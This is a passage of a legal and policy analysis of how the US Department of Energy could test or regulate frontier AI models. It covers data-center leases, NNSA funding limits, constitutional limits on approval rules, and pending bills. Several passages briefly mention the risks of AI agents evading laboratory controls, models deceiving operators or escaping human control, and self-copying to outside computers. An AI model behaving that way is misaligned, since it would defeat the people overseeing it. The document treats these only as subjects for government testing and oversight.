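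The Department of Energy says the mission now includes a consortium for companies and universities, which operates through TechWerx, an intermediary that the research institute RTI International runs for the department. In July 2026 the White House announced plans to invest $5 billion, and the department selected 278 projects involving 342 institutions, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026).

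A company that left the mission could lose funding, scientific data and time on the department's supercomputers. The department would lose the AI tools and computing credits that, Wilkinson reported, companies are contributing to the consortium. The department cannot easily impose demanding conditions on a donor, particularly one that could offer the same tools to universities instead.

### Data centers on department land

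In April 2025 the department identified 16 federal sites that might suit AI data centers. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* followed in July, when it chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It later made a separate deal for Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment site in Ohio. The main decisions so far are:

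- Portsmouth, March 20, 2026. SB Energy, part of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans 10 gigawatts of new generation for a 10-gigawatt data center development, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).
- Savannah River, July 20, 2026. NNSA (2026) chose Amentum, a government contractor, to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of generation. NNSA stressed that this was not a final award.
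- Paducah, July 29, 2026. The investment company Brookfield is to build and run a 1.8-gigawatt campus, and NextEra Energy is to supply the power. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) put the private investment at more than $100 billion.
- Oak Ridge, August 2026. The department turned down the proposals it had received, at least for now, to concentrate on finishing the Portsmouth and Paducah leases, as Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported.

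The department published some of the terms in its solicitations. In Idaho, it expected up to 18 months for development, one or two years for construction and at least ten years of operation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Tenants would pay mainly in cash and receive no federal funding from the solicitation, though they could discuss supplying computing to the department. The department's Oak Ridge solicitation, *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), has a draft ground lease as an appendix. Perkins Coie noted that tenants at all four sites would take the land "as is, where is" and that none of the solicitations included a purchase by the department. A lease on those terms would not entitle the department to use the tenant's computers or the models on them.

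The commitments the department announced for Portsmouth and Paducah concern electricity. SB Energy is to invest $4.2 billion in transmission lines with the local utility, and the Paducah developers are to generate more power than the campus needs. Neither announcement mentions safety tests, reports on training runs or a security standard for model weights. The final leases could still include such terms, but the department will have less leverage to obtain them once it has signed.

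Even a strict lease might not bind a frontier AI developer. The tenants SoftBank, Brookfield and Amentum are not frontier AI developers, though SoftBank is a large investor in OpenAI. A developer would probably rent computers from one of them, and the department could bind it to the lease conditions only by requiring the tenant to include them in its customers' contracts. A developer that disliked the conditions could rent from another company.

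### Section 3117 and NNSA's AI budget

NNSA may lack the money to test a willing developer's model for anything except nuclear risks. Section 3117 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025, covers NNSA's funds for AI research, AI programmes and the computers they need. In fiscal 2026 and every later year, NNSA can use these funds only "to support the nuclear security missions of the Administration".

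The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 3117*, added the limit to the Atomic Energy Defense Act as section 4816. The same law repealed that Act and restated most of it in title 10 of the U.S. Code. The limit is therefore now at 10 U.S.C. § 6340, according to a codification note on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints the Code.

Under the section's rule of construction, any other part of the department, or any other federal agency, can set up a lasting national security AI programme. NNSA's laboratories and weapons plants can support such a programme for an entity outside the department if that entity pays the full cost, including infrastructure and utilities, and the work does not interfere with the site's nuclear security mission.

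NNSA can clearly keep testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge. It has a good case for testing whether a model could break into a weapons plant's network, but not for a general study of attacks on banks and hospitals. The laboratories use AI agents themselves, so NNSA could pay for research on whether an agent might evade the controls on a laboratory's own systems. NNSA would find it harder to justify using the same budget to test every new commercial model for a tendency to escape human control. Its authority to test for biological risks is also doubtful. NNSA's general missions include reducing the danger from all weapons of mass destruction, but section 3117 refers only to nuclear security.

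Somebody else has to pay for testing these other risks. For example, CAISI could hire Lawrence Livermore to test a model's cyber abilities. A developer might also pay for its own test if the work supported a lasting national security programme, because the word "entity" is not limited to government agencies.

The exception for reimbursed work does not cover the rest of the department, such as the Office of Science, which oversees civilian laboratories including Argonne and Oak Ridge. That office could run tests at its own laboratories. It could probably also pay Los Alamos from its own budget, because the limit applies to NNSA's money, not to all of a weapons laboratory's work. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reported that the two weapons laboratories would lead 13 projects, including some on critical minerals. If the money for the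 minerals work comes from outside NNSA, the department seems to read the section this way, since minerals research is not obviously a nuclear security mission.

Section 3117 binds officials and places no duty on developers, but it leaves NNSA with less to offer a company that wants a single laboratory to check its model for every serious risk.

### Trading power and permits for security

Early in 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a much more ambitious bargain. The government would create "Special Compute Zones" for AI data centers of at least 5 gigawatts, on federal land and elsewhere. It would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and in return the companies would have to invest in protecting their models from the best state-backed hackers.

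IFP argued that the market produces too little security. The theft of a powerful model would harm the public as well as the developer, but a developer that spends enough to prevent it may fall behind competitors that do not. If strong security brought faster access to electricity, the spending would make commercial sense.

IFP's cost figures suggest that companies would want the speed much more than cheap power. IFP estimated that a data center's capital cost is about $45,000 per AI chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. Electricity adds about 5% of that annual amount, roughly $560. Many companies might accept expensive security rules to avoid leaving a chip idle for a year, but few would do so to save part of $560.

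President Biden had tried a weaker version in January 2025, in an executive order that offered federal land for AI data centers and set some security requirements. IFP considered those requirements inadequate and objected that the order demanded clean energy, which would exclude gas turbines. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before the department asked companies to bid for its sites.

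However, these conditions bind only firms that want the benefit. A developer that already takes security seriously would give up little by accepting them, but a careless one could build on private land instead. Building on the department's sites may not be fast enough to persuade that developer to use them. The Paducah developers expect to finish construction in 2031 and still need the state regulator's approval of their power agreement. In 2024, xAI took 122 days to set up its first large computing cluster, a far smaller project, in a former Memphis factory.

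IFP's proposal partly answers the objection, because the zones could include private land and the government would offer permits, financing and sites. If power remains scarce, most developers might want to join. But each developer that found its own gas turbines and a cooperative state government would weaken the federal government's bargaining position, and officials eager to see data centers built would be tempted to relax the security terms.

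A developer could also satisfy the terms at one site without making its models much safer from theft. It might train a model in a heavily guarded data center, then copy the weights to dozens of ordinary ones to serve customers, and a thief would target the least secure. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover the weights wherever the developer kept them, and the developer would probably want a lot of electricity in return.

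## How courts would limit a broad reading of these powers

Officials who could not get a developer's agreement might read existing statutes more broadly. A court could find that Congress never gave the Energy Department the power it claimed, and Congress could fix that by passing a new law. A court could also find that the department's demand violated the Constitution, in which case a new law would help only if it avoided the violation.

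### A rule requiring approval before release

Suppose the Secretary of Energy bars companies from releasing any model trained with more than 10^26 operations until a national laboratory has tested it and the department has approved it. The Secretary cites the power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" under the Defense Production Act, with the department's electricity powers and nuclear security missions as further support, and a developer sues.

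The government could not rely on the President's constitutional powers alone. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike because the military needed the steel. The Defense Production Act had its own procedure for taking property, but the government's lawyers thought it was too slow. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman in *Youngstown*. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which later judges have relied on heavily, explains that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress opposes it. Congress had rejected a similar seizure power in 1947, so Truman's claim fell into the weakest category.

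Congress has not clearly opposed federal approval of AI models. It has not passed bills such as S. 2938, which would require testing before release, but that is different from rejecting the idea. The Secretary's rule would therefore probably fall in Jackson's uncertain middle category. Jackson would give Presidents wide latitude to use force against the outside world, but not in a domestic economic dispute. A developer selling software to Americans could cite that distinction with some confidence.

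The Secretary would therefore need a statute, and judges now defer less to agencies' interpretations of statutes. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court overruled that decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's view, particularly one it has held consistently since the law passed, but the Energy Department has no history of reading "allocate" to cover the approval of software.

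After *Loper Bright*, courts still respect discretion that Congress expressly grants. The Defense Production Act lets the President decide what is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", so a judge would probably accept a finding that some AI models threaten national defense. But the judge would decide independently whether the power to allocate facilities includes forbidding a company to release its own product.

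The major questions doctrine would make the Secretary's case even harder. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency claimed that its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" let it shift the country's electricity supply away from coal. The Court accepted that the words might be read that way but required clear authorization from Congress, because the agency had found an enormous power in a little-used provision, Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme, and the agency did not usually have expertise in deciding the national mix of fuels.

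Most of this reasoning applies to the Secretary's rule, which would use a 1950 law about military supply to govern an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The government has one useful precedent from the Korean War, when officials used the Act to require approval before companies could start many commercial buildings, though their purpose was to save steel and other scarce materials. The argument about expertise would also be weaker if the rule covered only nuclear weapons knowledge, which the department understands better than anyone else.

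### The 2026 tariff decision

The Supreme Court considered a similar claim in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a President "regulate" importation after declaring an emergency about a foreign threat. The Court held, six to three, that the law did not authorize tariffs.

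Chief Justice Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. He rejected an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes and noted that no President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in half a century. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough without the doctrine. All six agreed that IEEPA's long list of specific powers does not include the power to impose tariffs.

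A developer could make the same argument from the text. The Atomic Energy Act expressly requires a license for a reactor, and the Defense Production Act has no comparable requirement for a product. This argument could persuade judges who dislike the major questions doctrine. But the comparison with the tariffs is imperfect, because tariffs are taxes, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. Controlling the sale of a dangerous product is a more ordinary kind of regulation, so a court would have less reason to be suspicious of the Secretary's rule than of the tariffs.

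### Whether national security changes the reading

The government would reply that courts read national security laws more broadly than other laws. Justice Kavanaugh made a version of this argument in his *Learning Resources* dissent, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined. He wrote that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute, and that Congress uses broad language in that field so that Presidents can respond to events. His best example was *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG, Inc.* (1976), in which the Court read a power to "adjust the imports" of oil as allowing license fees, even though the provision did not mention fees.

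Roberts refused to make an exception for tariffs because the President has no peacetime power of his own to impose them, but he left open how courts should treat other powers that affect foreign relations. Three justices took each side and three did not need the doctrine, so the Court has no majority for or against a national security exception.

That uncertainty is unlikely to help the Energy Department much. Kavanaugh was writing mainly about laws directed at other countries, while the Secretary's rule would stop an American company from selling a product to Americans. The Supreme Court rejected Truman's order even though it was meant to secure steel for the Korean War. The D.C. Circuit also showed little deference in September 2026, when it rejected the department's claim that it alone could decide whether an electricity emergency existed.

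Even if the exception applied, a judge would still have to interpret the statute, but without a presumption against the government. That could help the department where the statute's text nearly supports its action, as with a subpoena for tests of nuclear weapons knowledge, but it would not let the department treat a power to "allocate" as a power to "license".

The best recent example of a broad claim of authority that worked, at least for a time, is the Commerce Department's June 12, 2026 order that Anthropic deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. He thought the legal authority was plausible but uncertain, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers who use American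 software over the internet. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce letter cited a rule on military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, but applied to foreigners from every country. Commerce would also have to argue that answering a prompt "releases" the model's technology, although the user never sees the weights or source code. In 2016, the department said that potential access to technology alone was not a release. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued within two weeks, arguing that the order exceeded the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

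The order had a practical effect before any court could rule on its legality. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress argues that the threat of export controls has made the framework voluntary in name only. That seems to describe the pressure on developers accurately, but that pressure gives the Energy Department no legal authority, and the department's statutes are a weaker basis for a release ban than export law is.

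### Model weights and code as speech

If Congress passed a law clearly requiring testing and approval, these arguments about authority would mostly disappear. The developer would then turn to the First Amendment, and its claim would depend partly on whether publishing a model counts as speech.

The most important recent decision, issued by the Third Circuit in February 2026, concerns a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give unlicensed residents computer files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that all code is speech. The court disagreed and held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. To decide whether code is covered, a court has to consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what ideas it expresses, if any. The company lost because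 its complaint did not explain these things.

Other courts have protected code more broadly. The Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, the version programmers read and write, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Second Circuit extended protection to object code, the version a computer runs, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict. According to its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), the courts disagree about when to consider what code does: the Sixth Circuit does so only after deciding that the First Amendment applies, and the Third Circuit does so before. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25 (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026).

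Model weights are a hard case under either approach. They look functional because a computer uses them and nobody reads them for their ideas. But developers often publish weights so that other researchers can study and improve the model, and a court might compare that to programmers sharing code. A court that followed the Third Circuit would require the developer to produce evidence that researchers use the weights this way.

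A company that offers a model only through its own website publishes no weights, so to invoke the First Amendment it would have to argue that the model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida federal judge refused a chatbot company's request to dismiss a claim over a teenager's suicide on First Amendment grounds. The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the Constitution protects what chatbots write.

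Winning this point would not necessarily defeat a testing law. The courts in *Junger* and *Corley* both called for intermediate scrutiny, under which a law can survive if it serves an important interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary. The *Corley* court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs because Congress was concerned with what the program did, not with any idea it expressed. Congress could write an AI law similarly, to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon or break into computers. If approval depended on the political views a model expressed, a court would apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

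### Prior restraint and fair procedure

A requirement to get official approval before speaking is the classic prior restraint. If a model's weights or answers are speech, courts would therefore be deeply suspicious of a ban on releasing them, even though one district judge stopped *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

Courts have allowed some approval systems if the procedure is fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required that the censor decide within a short fixed period, that a judge rule promptly, and that the censor bear the burden of proof. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse approval because they dislike the speaker. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled against export licensing for encryption software partly because the licensing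 system lacked such protections, but the court later withdrew the opinion.

The law on technical files is unsettled. In an earlier case, Defense Distributed challenged a federal requirement to get approval before posting its gun files online. The judge refused to suspend the requirement, finding that the public interest favored the government, according to Midpage's summary of *Defense Distributed v. United States*. No appeals court has decided how *Freedman* applies to model weights.

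A carefully drafted testing law could follow *Freedman* anyway. It might give the government 60 days to test a model and let the developer release it if officials did not act by then. To block the model for longer, the government would have to convince a judge that the model had crossed a danger threshold published in advance. The developer could publish papers about the model in the meantime. The deadline would make the law less useful to the government, because some dangerous abilities may take longer than 60 days to find.

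These procedures would also help with due process, because the Fifth Amendment usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something important. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin held that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic that chance when it labelled the company a supply chain risk. She also found that the label was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had a separate, narrower challenge pending in the federal appeals court in Washington.

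The retaliation ruling would matter under any testing law. Even if the law's procedures were fair, officials would violate the First Amendment by using the law to punish a developer for criticizing them. The developer would need evidence of that motive, which is not always available.

### Reports about a model's risks

A testing law would probably require developers to write reports, which raises a different First Amendment problem. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts apply to compelled disclosures by companies. The most lenient, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), allows many requirements to state plain, uncontroversial facts about a product. Under an intermediate test, the government must show that a rule about commercial speech directly advances a substantial interest and is not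 broader than necessary. The third standard, strict scrutiny, applies to most other orders to make particular statements.

xAI's lawsuit to block California's AB 2013 is an early test of how these standards apply to AI. The law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but he used the intermediate test and warned that xAI might still win its speech claim. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief on May 15, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

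The Ninth Circuit has been particularly skeptical of requirements to give opinions. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe how it blocked a California law that made online services assess whether their products might expose children to harmful content. Keeping such assessments confidential may not solve the problem, because the court blocked the law even though it required companies to give the assessments to the state's attorney general, not to publish them.

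This case law gives Congress a reason to have government scientists do the testing. If a federal law ordered a developer to write an essay on whether its model might escape human control, the developer could object that the law forced it to express the government's concerns in its own words. It would have a weaker objection to handing over existing test scores or letting government scientists run their own tests, since neither requires it to express an opinion.

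### Subpoenas and inspections

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes, but a subpoena for documents is fairly easy to justify. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court required only that the agency have authority for its inquiry, that its demand be reasonably definite and that the information be relevant. A company must also have a chance to object before it faces a penalty. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because a hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot.

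That ruling also affects existing powers. If officials arrived at a data center to inspect it under section 705 of the Defense Production Act and threatened to prosecute anyone who refused, the developer could argue that this use of the Act was unconstitutional for the same reason as the Los Angeles law. Officials could avoid this by letting the developer go to a judge before the inspection.

Inspectors usually need a warrant to enter private areas. The leading case, *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), involved a workplace safety inspector who tried to search an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho without one. The Court required a warrant but said the inspector could get one without evidence of a violation, by relying on a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to visit. A similar warrant might let officials inspect each AI developer twice a year.

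As an exception, the government can inspect businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant if it has a substantial interest, needs to arrive unannounced, and acts under a law that limits the time, place and scope of inspections. In *Patel*, the Court said its decisions had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. Frontier AI would not qualify today, because no federal law regulates it closely.

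A new law might change that. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court held that closely regulated industries need not be old ones, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry that might need warrantless inspections. Developers that have warned publicly of catastrophe would also struggle to deny that their work poses serious risks. But no court has decided whether AI development counts as a closely regulated industry, and Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring a warrant except in an emergency, such as a model copying itself onto outside computers.

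Testing a model differs from inspecting an office or reading a file because it can create new information and use the company's computers. A laboratory might, for example, send an unreleased model a million prompts on the developer's own servers. The nearest precedents involve samples and measurements. In *Plum Creek Lumber Co. v. Hutton* (1979), the Ninth Circuit refused to make a lumber company let workers wear devices that measured noise and air quality, because neither the safety statute nor the rules clearly provided for them. A testing law should therefore state that officials can run new tests, and specify how much computing they can use and whether they can alter the model to bypass its safeguards.

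### Trade secrets and weights

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Pesticide makers had to give the EPA their research data to get permission to sell their products, and the agency could use one company's data to assess a rival's application. The Court held that this could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. It found no taking for data submitted after 1978, because the law then told companies how the agency might use their data and Monsanto still chose to submit it in return for permission to sell.

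Congress could try to put AI developers in Monsanto's position after 1978 by stating exactly what they must submit and how officials may use it. A developer would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government had required raisin growers to give up part of their crop. The Court rejected the argument that the growers had agreed to this by choosing to sell raisins. It distinguished *Monsanto*, reasoning that permission to sell a dangerous chemical is a valuable government benefit, whereas selling raisins is an ordinary activity that requires no such benefit.

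A frontier model is probably closer to a pesticide than to a raisin, at least if Congress has good evidence that it can help people make weapons. The pesticide comparison is weaker for a law that covers every large model, including many that turn out to be harmless. No court has decided the question for model weights.

The xAI case shows what evidence a developer would need. The company argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets. The judge accepted that details of training data might qualify, but found that xAI had described its secrets too generally, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already published the required summaries, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, which made it harder for xAI to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable. A developer ordered to hand over its weights could show this much more easily, since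 the weights are the product itself and a competitor could run a copy.

Whether a court found a taking would depend largely on what the government did with the weights. If a laboratory tested them on an isolated computer and then deleted them, the developer would have lost little unless someone stole them. If the laboratory kept a copy for its own research, or let another company learn from it, the government would be using the developer's property for itself. A testing law could forbid those uses, punish leaks and let developers keep the weights on their own machines unless the test required a copy. A visit by testers is easier to defend because the Supreme Court indicated in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) that reasonable health and safety inspections generally are not takings.

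A takings claim would also be unlikely to stop the test. In *Monsanto*, the Court refused to block the pesticide law because the company could sue for compensation afterwards. A developer that lost control of its weights could also sue, and the compensation might reach billions of dollars.

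## Bills to write an AI program into the department's law

Since 2023, members of both parties have introduced bills that would give the Energy Department a formal role in AI. Some would require developers to submit to tests. A second, larger group would expand the department's own work by ordering the Secretary to set up programmes, authorizing money for the national laboratories and encouraging partnerships with companies. The bills in the second group would place no legal obligations on frontier AI developers, but passing one could still change what the department can demand later.

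### The Department of Energy AI Act

Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who chaired the Senate energy committee, and Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska proposed the most ambitious version, the *Department of Energy AI Act* (S. 4664), on July 10, 2024. As introduced, the bill required the Secretary to establish "a centralized AI program" within 180 days. The program would collect scientific data for training AI, build computers, develop models and adapt them to the department's work in science, energy and national security.

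The national laboratories would have run at least eight new research centers, each with at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. The Secretary would also have had to hire and train at least 500 researchers. The bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. An authorization only permits later funding, so Congress would still have had to provide the money through a separate appropriations law.

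The part of the bill closest to AI safety would have required the Secretary to "carry out a comprehensive program to evaluate and mitigate safety and security risks" of AI systems, after consulting defense, intelligence, homeland security and commerce officials. The department would have had to classify the risks relevant to its missions, including seven abilities listed in the bill. Helping to generate nuclear weapons information was a familiar subject for the department, but deceiving a human operator or acting autonomously "in ways that conflict with human intentions" would have been a significant addition, because the department's current statutes give it little basis for investigating whether a commercial model might escape human control.

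The bill contained no subpoena power, inspection power or penalty, so the department could have evaluated a developer's model only if the developer consented or the model was already on the market. It told the Secretary to "seek to establish partnerships" with companies and to protect any information they shared. It defined "frontier AI" to include any model with more than a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), but it used the term only to describe research that the department should do, not to set a threshold for regulation.

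Another clause would have required the Secretary to develop "capabilities" that private companies could readily apply, so that open-science models would be "released responsibly, securely, and in the national interest". Companies would not have had to use those capabilities.

AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, correctly classifies the bill as applying mainly to the government. However, one section would eventually have bound some private companies, namely electric utilities. The section directed FERC to begin a rulemaking "to require public utility transmission providers" to adopt good practices, including the use of AI, when they review requests to connect power plants to the grid.

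The Senate energy committee approved Manchin and Murkowski's rewritten version of the Department of Energy AI Act on November 19, 2024. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar two days later, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). It died without a floor vote when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Manchin left the Senate at the same time.

### The smaller House bill

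Representative Brandon Williams, a New York Republican who became NNSA's administrator a year later, introduced H.R. 9671 on September 18, 2024, with Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat. The *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024) proposed authorizing $300 million a year for six years, an eighth of the Senate bill's annual figure. It called for two research institutes, compared with the Senate bill's eight centers, and "at least one data center testbed" for making AI hardware and software more energy-efficient.

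The House bill also required much less on risk. The department would still have had to classify AI risks, but the bill left out the list of seven abilities and the programme to evaluate them. The Secretary would have reviewed the department's policies for managing risk in its own AI projects. The bill named seven offices that the Secretary should coordinate, and NNSA was not among them.

Private companies could have received money under the bill because they were among the "eligible entities" to which the Secretary "shall award financial assistance." They could also have contributed money, since the Secretary "may request, accept, and provide funds" for joint projects, but the Secretary could not have given donors special consideration in return. The provision closest to a rule for developers required guidance on the "ethical, safe, and responsible conduct" of research that the department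 funds and that takes place at its laboratories. A developer could have avoided the guidance by declining the money.

The House Science Committee approved an amended version by voice vote a week after the bill was introduced. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) lists no later action, and this bill also died in January 2025.

### Joint testbeds with the standards institute

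Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico, home to the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, had already proposed a more modest arrangement in 2023. Under his TEST AI Act, the department and NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, would set up testbeds, which are facilities for repeatable tests of a technology. According to his office's *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023), the tests were meant to improve "commercial and federal AI systems", and some testbeds would be classified.

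Luján and four colleagues from both parties introduced a new version, S. 1633, on May 7, 2025. This bill, the *TEST AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), is narrower because it covers only AI systems "used by Federal agencies". It would require the Secretaries of Commerce and Energy to sign a memorandum of understanding giving NIST access to the department's staff and facilities, but the Energy Secretary would decide how much access was necessary.

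A developer's model could end up in one of these testbeds because an agency had bought it. The bill would not require the developer to supply the model or fix any flaws the tests revealed. The testbeds might still affect developers indirectly if agencies wrote the resulting standards into their purchasing contracts.

The schedule is slow for a technology that changes quickly. Officials would have 180 days to sign the memorandum, another 90 to set up a working group and a further year to produce a strategy. If they used all that time, the strategy would be ready about 21 months after the bill became law, three months before the testbeds were due.

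The Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act would codify work that NIST and the department already do together on evaluating AI models, according to Senator Durbin's office (2025). The American Institute of Physics (2025) lists no action on the bill since its introduction. A 2026 Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952), also includes a joint testbed, but that testbed is for discovering new materials, according to the text published by the U.S. Congress.

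### The GENESIS Act

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order, so a later President could end it the same way. On December 2, 2025, eight days after Trump signed the order, Representative Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to write it into law. The *GENESIS Act* (2025) has one operative sentence, which would give Executive Order 14363 "the force and effect of law". Kennedy's office presented the bill as a way to empower the national laboratories.

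The order instructs the Secretary to take steps such as drawing up standard agreements for partners. Giving the order the force of law would make those steps a statutory duty for the Secretary, but it would not impose rules on companies. A developer would still be free not to sign an agreement.

The sentence begins "Notwithstanding any other provision of law", but that phrase probably would not free the mission from limits in other statutes, including section 3117's restriction on NNSA's AI spending. Like most executive orders, this one requires officials to carry it out consistently with applicable law and within the money available, and Congress would be enacting that condition along with the rest of the order. The bill authorizes no money of its own. It was still in the House Science Committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *GENESIS Act* (2025).

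### H.R. 9363 and the Commerce Department's lead

The House Science Committee has shown more interest in a bill that would confirm the Commerce Department's lead. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on June 18, 2026, with four co-sponsors. The committee approved it 29 to 0 that month. Under the substitute text the committee adopted, the Secretary of Commerce "shall establish" a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST, which would give work much like CAISI's a basis in statute.

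The center would set up a process for developers to make "a voluntary agreement" on tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It could also evaluate other models, presumably ones it could buy or download. The Energy Secretary would have a small role, as one of several officials the center's director "shall consult", but the bill does not name the Secretary among those who would help define which AI systems the center covers. At the same meeting, the committee approved H.R. 9372, a bill on measuring data centers' energy and water use, which also puts NIST in charge and has it consult the department.

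H.R. 9363 would give the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". If a developer gives the center information, the bill would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using it "to regulate an activity" of that developer related to the information.

This restriction could reduce the Energy Department's existing power. Suppose a developer gives the center internal test results showing that its model reveals Restricted Data. The department could ask the Attorney General to seek an injunction under the Atomic Energy Act, but the developer would argue that H.R. 9363 barred the government from using the results. The government could reply that asking a court to stop a violation of an existing law is not regulation. If the center had run the tests itself, the government could also argue that the developer had not provided the results. The bill does not settle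 either point.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for the center and lets it hire up to 15 technical experts at special rates of pay. A center of that size would probably need the national laboratories for classified nuclear tests. Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the authorization to $100 million but withdrew it. In August 2026, Modern Action's *AI Security and Innovation Act* still listed the committee vote as the latest action. Like the GENESIS Act and S. 1633, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

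### Money for the department's AI work

Supporters of codification hope it would bring steadier funding. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, said in November 2026 that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would provide up to about $467.8 million for Genesis-related work across three offices. The department is operating under the September stopgap law until Congress agrees on a budget.

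The Genesis Mission has received funding but has not been written into law. Section 50404 of the 2025 budget reconciliation law provided $150 million for AI partnerships between laboratories and companies, according to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization* (2025). IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that the same law gave NNSA $115 million, and that most of the mission's funding comes from the department's regular annual budget.

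A new authorization would give the department a larger figure to cite in these negotiations, such as the $2.4 billion in Manchin's bill, which is about five times the amount in the Senate draft. But Congress can authorize a programme and fund only part of it, so a codified Genesis Mission would face the same annual argument over money. Gil described the mission as a "decade-long endeavor" that needs Congress to make it "their own". Codification might help most over that longer period, since laboratories can recruit staff and plan new computers more confidently when a programme has a basis in law.

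### A statutory mission as the basis for a subpoena

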